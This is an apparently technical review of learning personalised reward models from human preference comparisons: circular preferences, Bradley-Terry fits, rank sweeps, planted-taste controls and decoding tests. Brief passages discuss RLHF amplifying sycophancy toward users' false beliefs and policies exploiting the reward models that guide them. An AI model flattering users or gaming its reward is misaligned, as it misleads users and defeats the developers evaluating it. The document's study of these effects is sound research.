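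The paper's results about how people discount future rewards have no counterpart in a single choice between two responses.

### When the fit reverses the sign of a reward gap

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a counterexample with four responses. Responses a and b agree with a false belief in the prompt, and c and d correct it. Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% and c to b 64%, so their preferences are circular. The log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one average +0.32, weighted by how often the starting model writes each response. If a reward function reproduced these choices, the average reward would be higher for agreeing responses by that amount. In the best Bradley–Terry fit, it is lower by 0.07.

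The fit is not necessarily wrong. The positive average comes entirely from the lopsided pair of b and d. Across all such pairs, raters choose the agreeing response only 48% of the time, so the negative sign matches the win rate. There is no true reward gap to determine which sign is correct, so a developer has to decide which summary of the choices matters.

The paper also proves a condition that guarantees the fitted gap has the correct sign. Suppose the true and fitted probabilities for these pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones are off by ε on average. The fitted gap is then positive whenever the average log-odds exceed ε/(δ(1 − δ)). For δ = 10% and an average error of two percentage points, the threshold is 0.22. But δ has to cover every pair, so one nearly unanimous pair is enough to make the guarantee useless. In the counterexample, δ is 2% and the average error is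 about 17 points, which puts the threshold near 9.

### Learning the choice model, or collecting other feedback

The developer could try to learn how the user chooses along with what the user wants. Xing shows that the two can't be separated using choices alone, because for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of default tendencies reproduces the observed probabilities exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review similar attempts in inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that learning both from a single stream of behaviour always admits degenerate solutions if the learner favours simple explanations. To separate the two, the developer needs outside information, such as response times or a known rate of random answers.

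Other kinds of feedback may also provide information about what a user wants. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers one reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and signals to stop, with a separate model of how a person produces each kind. In one test on three small grid worlds, the simulated comparisons were almost coin flips (β = 0.01), but the learner assumed a nearly consistent judge (β = 5). With comparisons alone, the resulting policy's return fell to 79%, 25% and 55% of its value with correctly modelled comparisons. With all four kinds of feedback, it stayed at 90% or more. Corrupting the demonstrations instead lowered the combined method's return much more, to between 38% and 77%.

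This is weaker evidence about misspecification than it appears. The comparisons differed from the assumed model only in β, and Skalse and Abate prove that this error is harmless with unlimited data. The learner had only 64 comparisons, and near-random answers carry little information, which probably explains much of the loss. The test also used simulated feedback and a true reward function, so it can't show what happens when a user has circular preferences, which no reward function can reproduce, however many ratings the learner collects.

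### Modelling preferences without a reward

A more radical remedy is to predict choices directly. The General Preference Model, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes, gives each response a vector in place of a single reward. It computes a score from the two vectors in a pair, and the score changes sign when the responses swap places. With two numbers per response, the score can be

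s(y, y′) = v₁v′₂ − v₂v′₁, and P(user prefers y to y′) = σ(s(y, y′)).

If the second number is always 1, the score is v₁ − v′₁, so the Bradley–Terry model is a special case. For the user with the 70% cycle, A, B and C can sit equally spaced around a circle of radius 1. Each score in the cycle is then 0.87, which gives a probability of 70%.

But a circular preference leaves no best response to train towards. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the preference probabilities as a game in which two players each offer a response, and the player whose response the user prefers wins. In the 70% cycle, any fixed response loses to another one 70% of the time, so the best strategy is to offer each response a third of the time. Equal rewards would leave the starting model's mixture of responses unchanged, and that mixture may already be close to equal thirds. The preference model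 helps more when only some of the responses are available. Given just A and B, it picks A, which this user prefers 70% of the time, while equal rewards don't distinguish between the two.

A preference model that doesn't assume a reward function is more flexible but needs more data. With a reward function, the gap between responses A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so nine comparisons, repeated often enough, can determine all the reward gaps among ten responses. Without one, the model has 45 separate probabilities to learn, one for each pair. Real models generalise between similar responses, but they still can't infer the result of A against C from the results of A against B and B against C.

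*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) gives a heuristic argument that optimisation can exploit preference models more easily than reward models. In its experiment, five preference models trained on separate sets of prompts were jointly wrong on 24% of held-out comparisons, and on 41% of the tenth of comparisons where they disagreed most. A language model supplied the labels, and the experiment included no reward model, so these figures don't show which kind of model is more accurate.

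### When each user has few comparisons

These failures are harder to detect for a single user. Fifteen comparisons on fifteen different prompts can't reveal a cycle, because no two of them share a response. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 70% cycle at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need roughly 50 answers about the same three responses. Detecting that the fitted gaps don't add up in the random-answer example (gaps of 4, 1 and 5) would take about 1,900 answers.

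Random answers also have more influence in a short record. Suppose a user makes ten comparisons that each have a true gap of 4. If 10% of answers are random, the chance that at least one choice goes against the better response is 50%, compared with 17% under the Bradley–Terry model. One such choice lowers the fitted gap to 2.2. The developer can't tell from ten answers whether the user was careless or has a weaker preference. Inattention makes this worse. Xing shows that halving attention to a difference quadruples the number of comparisons needed to learn which response is better.

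A personal preference model would have to fit many more weights to a user's already short record. With eight shared features, the user has eight weights, and the model adds 28 more if the score also depends on every pair of features in the way the formula above combines v₁ and v₂. For a user with fifteen comparisons, the reward function is still the better choice. The developer can estimate an average rate of random answers from everyone's data and use the personal weights only to represent what the user wants. A preference model makes more sense for the population as a whole, or for the rare user who has answered hundreds of questions about overlapping sets of responses.

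## Testing whether the class fits real users

A developer never observes a user's true reward function, so they can't directly check whether the class contains it. They can check whether fitted rewards predict choices not used in the fit and lead to responses the user likes better. Five tests do this: comparing each user's own reward with other people's, varying the rank, looking at users one at a time, planting a known preference, and trying out the resulting policy.

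The study by Eldagla and colleagues is the most thorough attempt so far and covers most of the first four. They used data from 200 Community Alignment users with at least 50 usable comparisons each, and from 1,029 PRISM users. Their model puts signed weights on learned linear features. These features take as input a list of 4,096 numbers from Skywork, a pretrained reward model that is the same for all users. On Community Alignment they held out whole conversation turns. Holding out single comparisons instead can put the same response in both the training and test data, and the model can then score well by memorising which responses win.

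### Compare the user's own reward with other people's

One test is to score each user's held-out comparisons with the pooled reward, the user's own reward, and the reward of another user chosen at random. The pooled reward is learned from far more data than any personal one, so it can predict better than the user's own reward just because it is less noisy. Another user's reward is about as noisy as the user's own, so if the user's own reward predicts better, that is probably because it matches the user's tastes.

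| Own reward against another user's | Own reward against the pooled reward | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Users differ, and the class captures some of it |
| Better | Same or worse | Users differ, but the personal estimates are still too noisy to use |
| Same | Same | The fit found no usable personal taste |
| Same | Worse | The personal weights are mostly noise |

On both real datasets, the gap between the user's own reward and another user's was about zero.

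A second comparison on Community Alignment supports the same conclusion. The Skywork model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices, and the fitted model predicted 3.0 percentage points more. The gain remained when Eldagla and colleagues set every user's departure from the common weights to zero, so that all users shared one reward direction. The per-user terms contributed −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across ranks and random seeds.

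An overly strong penalty on personal weights could produce this result, so they tried nine penalty strengths. Even with no penalty, the per-user terms contributed −0.12 ± 0.24 points. They also found no gain among the users with the most data, either the 141 with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

Personal weights did not help new users either. The researchers fitted the model to 140 users, then froze the shared part and fitted personal weights for the other 60.

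| Comparisons from each new user | Shared direction only | With personal weights | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The shared direction beat the Skywork model by 2.9 points on these 60 people, almost the same gain as for the users it was fitted to.

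PRISM gave a similar result. On one split, the Skywork model predicted 59.0% of held-out choices and the shared direction predicted 63.3%. Personal weights brought no reliable benefit. This evidence is weaker than the Community Alignment result because PRISM has about a tenth as much data per user.

The shared direction fitted to PRISM predicted only 59.8% of choices on Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for the Skywork model, so it isn't a universal human taste either. It is also hard to say what the direction represents. On Community Alignment it aligns weakly with confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting, but these labels depend on which language model wrote the examples that define each concept. For repetition, examples from two language models gave opposite directions. Two separate halves of a larger sample of 941 users also produced different directions, with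 a cosine of only 0.37 (1 would mean identical). Yet the two directions predicted held-out choices almost equally well, and their scores had a correlation of 0.92. A developer checking whether two rewards differ should therefore compare their predictions rather than their weights.

### Vary the rank

The next test is to fit the model at several ranks and plot its accuracy on training and held-out comparisons. If held-out accuracy rises and then levels off, the directions added before it leveled off captured real differences between users. If it is flat from rank 1, the added directions are not helping. If it falls while training accuracy rises, the model is overfitting.

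Eldagla and colleagues chose their penalties once, at rank 8, and reused them at every other rank, so that changing the rank wouldn't also change the penalties. On Community Alignment, their model's accuracy was flat from rank 1 to rank 20, while LoRe's fell. LoRe was 0.4 points less accurate than the Skywork model at rank 1 and 3.2 points less accurate from rank 5 upwards. Overfitting explains LoRe's decline better than the possibility that users differ along a single direction, because LoRe reproduced nearly all its training comparisons and the more heavily penalised model did not get worse as the rank rose.

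Accuracy can level off at a rank lower than the number of things people care about. In a simulated population whose tastes involved ten concepts, accuracy stopped improving by rank 4, probably because many of the concepts overlap in the embedding. A rank sweep also can't reveal a missing feature, because every rank uses the same 4,096-number embedding. To find one, the developer has to change the embedding.

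### Look at users one at a time

An average can hide gains for a minority of users. If personal weights raise accuracy by 20 points for 5% of users and lower it by 1 point for everyone else, the average gain is 0.05 points, which is too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

The result on Community Alignment does not rule out such a minority. Two standard deviations above the measured contribution is 0.31 points. With that as an upper limit, up to 6% of users, or 12 out of 200, could gain 20 points if the rest each lost 1 point.

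Finding those people takes many held-out comparisons per user. Suppose a user's own reward and the pooled reward are equally accurate but disagree on 30% of pairs. With 45 held-out comparisons, about what the median Community Alignment user has, roughly 1% of users would seem by luck to gain 20 points or more from their own reward. With 15 comparisons, about 12% would, or around 120 of the 1,029 PRISM users. The developer should therefore use half of the held-out comparisons to identify the users who seem to gain, and the other half to measure their gain.

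The errors can also show what the function class is missing. If the personal reward is wrong mostly when one response is much longer than the other, sometimes favoring the longer one and sometimes the shorter, the user may prefer a medium length, which a weight on length can't express.

### Plant a preference and see whether the method finds it

When the fit shows no personal taste, the developer needs to know whether the procedure would have detected one if it existed. To check, the developer can add a taste artificially and repeat the whole procedure.

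Eldagla and colleagues did this in two ways. They first built 60 simulated users, each of whom liked some of ten concepts and disliked others. A language model wrote 1,200 responses, and all users judged responses from this common pool, in 240 comparisons each on average. For 37% of the distinct pairs, at least one user preferred the first response and another the second, so no single reward could fit everyone. On one split of the data, the results were:

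| Reward used to predict held-out choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Skywork model | 48% |
| One direction for everybody | 52% |
| Another user's direction | 58% |
| The user's own fitted direction | 91% |
| The direction that generated the choices | 100% |

The method can find personal tastes of this kind, but these users were easy to fit. They never chose inconsistently, the researchers removed pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent, and every taste was a direction in the same embedding that the model uses. Realizability therefore held by construction, so the test couldn't show what happens when it fails. Even under these conditions, only about half of the users had a fitted direction closer to their own true direction than to any other user's.

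The other control used real PRISM pairs, with 15 comparisons per user. The researchers picked one direction in the embedding and altered the pairs so that one group of users favoured it and the other opposed it. Rewards learned separately for each user then predicted 88% of choices, while a single shared reward predicted 57%. On the unaltered pairs, the separate rewards predicted 54% and the shared reward 57%.

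So 15 comparisons are enough to find a strong taste, and the one Eldagla and colleagues planted was very strong. Even at its weakest, its size was half the typical length of the difference between two responses' embeddings. If real differences were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, the typical component along any one direction would be 1/64 of that length, and the planted signal would be about 32 times as large as that component. Real differences are not spread evenly, but the comparison suggests that a much weaker taste could go unnoticed. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their controls don't rule out weaker or differently encoded preferences.

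A more informative version would plant the same taste at many strengths, down to the point where the method misses it. The developer could then state the weakest taste the test would have found. It would also help to plant a taste outside the class, such as a preference for responses of about 200 words, and measure how much of it the fit recovers.

### What a null result can mean

A failure to find personal tastes has three main explanations, and the developer can investigate each one separately.

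Different users may hardly disagree. We can check this without a reward class by having several users judge the same pairs twice. If users repeat their own answers on 79% of pairs and two different users also agree on 79%, there is nothing to personalise. If different users agree on only 60%, their tastes differ, whether or not the class can express the difference.

The personal reward may fail to beat the pooled one because there is too little data per user. If so, it should gain on the pooled reward as comparisons accumulate, and eventually overtake it. On Community Alignment, it closed most of the gap as comparisons per user rose from 5 to 50 but never went ahead, and users with more than 200 comparisons showed no gain either. Lack of data therefore seems an unlikely explanation on Community Alignment, unless the tastes are weak, but it remains plausible on PRISM.

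The class may also miss what users disagree about. This is a serious possibility for both datasets, because the features came from a reward model trained without regard to who made each choice. Personal weights on such features didn't help in the simulations by Barreto and colleagues. Eldagla and colleagues learn their k directions from identified users, but only as linear combinations of features the pooled model already computes. The most useful next experiment would be to repeat their study with an embedding trained on identified users.

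### Why other studies report gains

Liu and colleagues tested their method on real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and found a modest benefit. Each of the five workers supplied 5,373 training comparisons and 1,238 test comparisons. The competing methods were a single low-rank update for everyone, a separate update for each worker, and a version of the shared-features method by Park and colleagues. With Llama-3 8B, Liu and colleagues' method beat the best of these by 1.4 points.

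With 6,190 test comparisons, each method's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.55 points. The gap is therefore probably real, though small. The 0.8-point gap with GPT-J 6B is about one standard error, if we treat the two accuracies as independent. The researchers tried three ways of training their model, and a different one did best for each language model, which makes the headline figures look slightly better than they should. Personalisation also did not help all five workers equally. The study is good evidence that sharing can help when users have very long records, but these workers made 24 times as many comparisons as the median Community Alignment user.

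Much larger gains come from data with designed disagreement between users. Chen and colleagues, who developed PAL, also used Reddit summaries, but in a version that replaces the workers' choices with a rule that the majority always prefers the longer summary and the minority the shorter one. PAL with two prototypes predicted 92.8% of choices for training users and 91.6% for new users with ten comparisons each. A non-personalised model predicted 58.9% and 55.4%. Since the population consists of two types, a class with two prototypes suits it almost perfectly.

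A second dataset, Pick-a-Filter, adds colour filters to images so that one group prefers red tones and the other blue. When every pair had filters, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, and a single reward function predicted 75.4%.

The comparison is less favourable to personalisation on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real choices between images. PAL predicted 70.0% of choices and PickScore, the previous best model, 68.0%, when both had trained on the first version of the dataset and the test excluded images that had leaked into training. But PAL could beat PickScore with a single prototype, which gives every user the same reward. The gain therefore reflects PAL's architecture and training more than individual taste. Chen and colleagues suspect that datasets of this kind contain little disagreement because the people who collect them give workers strict rubrics, which tell everyone to judge by the same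 standard. The same concern applies to the Reddit summaries, and may partly explain why Liu and colleagues' gain was small.

A data-formatting bug explains some published gains. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the code that Bose and colleagues released for LoRe, they found that it stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could tell the two apart by punctuation alone. After they corrected this, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, level with the Skywork model. In private correspondence, Bose and colleagues indicated that the bug had affected their published figures. The code was also supposed to keep the basis rewards close to the pretrained reward direction, but it took that direction from a column of an unrelated internal layer.

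*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan et al., 2025) also reports that LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce its PRISM results, because of a data preparation fault. The paper then examines PReF, another method that factorises users' rewards. PReF's "PRISM" results come from choices that GPT-4o-mini made while role-playing PRISM's participants, with exactly 50 simulated users for each of 1,809 response pairs. PReF relies on having several users judge the same pair, and the real PRISM data contain almost no such pairs.

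Rezk and colleagues then trained several personalised methods and a pooled model under the same conditions. On Reddit summaries with two opposed styles, PAL correctly predicted 87.0% of new users' choices, LoRe 82.6% and the pooled model 73.7%. On the full PRISM test set, the pooled model was the most accurate at 64.5%, followed by PReF at 62.7% and PAL at 62.5%. The main text reports a wider gap, 77.9% against 74.3%, but those figures are based on only one comparison from each of 139 users.

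| Data | Source of the disagreement | Best personalised method against one shared reward, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users (Eldagla and colleagues) | Designed | +39 |
| Reddit summaries by length (Chen and colleagues) | Designed | +34 |
| Pick-a-Filter (Chen and colleagues) | Designed | +20 |
| Reddit summaries with two styles (Rezk and colleagues) | Two opposed styles | +13 |
| Reddit summaries, five workers (Liu and colleagues) | Real choices | +1.4 or more |
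| Community Alignment (Eldagla and colleagues) | Real choices | −0.1 |
| PRISM (Rezk and colleagues) | Real choices | −1.8 |

The source of the disagreement explains most of this pattern. When users fall into opposed groups, a small class must succeed where a pooled model must fail. The amount of data per user may explain why Liu and colleagues found a gain where the others did not. The baseline also matters, since a well-tuned pooled model is hard to beat by more than a point or two. The question remains open, because the 2026 adaptation methods described earlier report gains of one to five points over pooled models on PRISM. Those methods use richer models than linear weights on frozen features, which is consistent with the suspicion that the linear class is too restrictive.

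### Check what the policy does

Predicting choices is only a means to better responses. Rezk and colleagues tested whether one leads to the other, using a technique called reward-guided decoding. The language model writes a response token by token (a token is a word or part of one), and each candidate token gets the score

log-probability under the language model + λ × reward.

This avoids training a separate policy for each user. Policy accuracy here means how often the combined score, summed over a whole response, is higher for the response the user chose than for the one the user rejected.

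Reward accuracy was a poor guide to policy accuracy. On Reddit summaries, Kendall's τ between the methods' rankings on the two measures was between 0.08 and 0.31, where 1 means the rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. LoRe did well on both, with 83% reward accuracy and 81% policy accuracy. A method with a small separate network for each user had 77% reward accuracy but only 50% to 55% policy accuracy, below the 62% to 65% of the language model with no reward.

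Rezk and colleagues describe a complete reversal on PRISM, where Poddar and colleagues' encoder method had the best policy accuracy despite a much lower reward accuracy than the pooled model. The evidence is thin, because the encoder's policy accuracy was at most 1.9 points higher than the pooled model's, with a standard error of about 4 points on 139 comparisons, and it was slightly lower with the two largest language models.

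Their most direct test compares generated text with what users wrote. In their Pref-LaMP dataset, each prompt is the abstract of a research paper and the ideal response is the title its author chose. They measure quality with ROUGE-1, which scores the word overlap between two texts. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter language model.

| Method | Reward accuracy | Word overlap with the author's title |
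|---|---|---|
| No reward and no examples | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating training steps | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| Random examples from the user in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Relevant examples from the user in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

Methods that differed by more than 30 points in reward accuracy produced titles of nearly the same quality. Showing the language model some of the user's earlier choices worked better than using any reward, at least for models with 3 billion parameters or more. It did not help the smallest model.

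I would not read this as a verdict on personalised rewards in general, though the practical warning stands.

The rejected title in each pair belongs to a similar paper, so a model can often identify the right title from the abstract alone. That would explain why the pooled reward does so well. Reward-guided decoding also applies the reward to unfinished sentences, while most of these reward models were trained on complete responses. Rezk and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that a reward model designed to score individual tokens did no better. In the simulations by Barreto and colleagues, which used the reward to choose among complete responses, better predictions did lead to responses that users preferred.

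The same experiments show why a developer shouldn't evaluate a policy with the reward model that guided it. The pooled reward scored titles generated with its guidance above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although word overlap rose by only half a point. Cai and colleagues warn that this kind of exploitation may be worse with personalised rewards, because each one is learned from a small and possibly narrow set of choices.

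*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark meant to predict how useful a reward model will be in practice. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of what that user wanted from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that follows the list and one that avoids it. Without seeing the list, the best reward model picked the answer that follows it 75.9% of the time in its best category. Given the list, Gemini 3 Flash picked that answer 98% to 99% of the time.

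The benchmark provides little evidence about whether a reward class fits. It has only one question per user, so it contains no history from which to estimate personal weights. To include PAL, Ma and colleagues had to replace each user's weights with a network that predicts them from a description of the user, trained on a different dataset. The adapted version scored between 49% and 51%, which is no evidence against the original. The pairs also don't completely isolate personal taste. Human raters scored the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, and a simple classifier using only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" picked the right answer 61% to 65% of the time.

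Benchmark accuracy is also only weakly linked to policy behaviour. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to select the best of 16 responses, and separately to train a small language model by reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting responses was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training. Neither correlation is significant at the 5% level, which would require about 0.89 with only six models. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy produced the second-best responses in both selection and training. Training with two others, which were right on about two-thirds of the benchmark, produced policies that met users' wishes less often than the untrained model did. The lack of a distance penalty in training probably worsened these results.

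For now, the only reliable test of a personalised policy is to ask the users. Each user compares a response from their own policy with one from the pooled policy, without knowing which is which. If users prefer the personalised response 55% of the time, the developer needs about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. No single user will make that many, but a thousand users can provide enough with one each.
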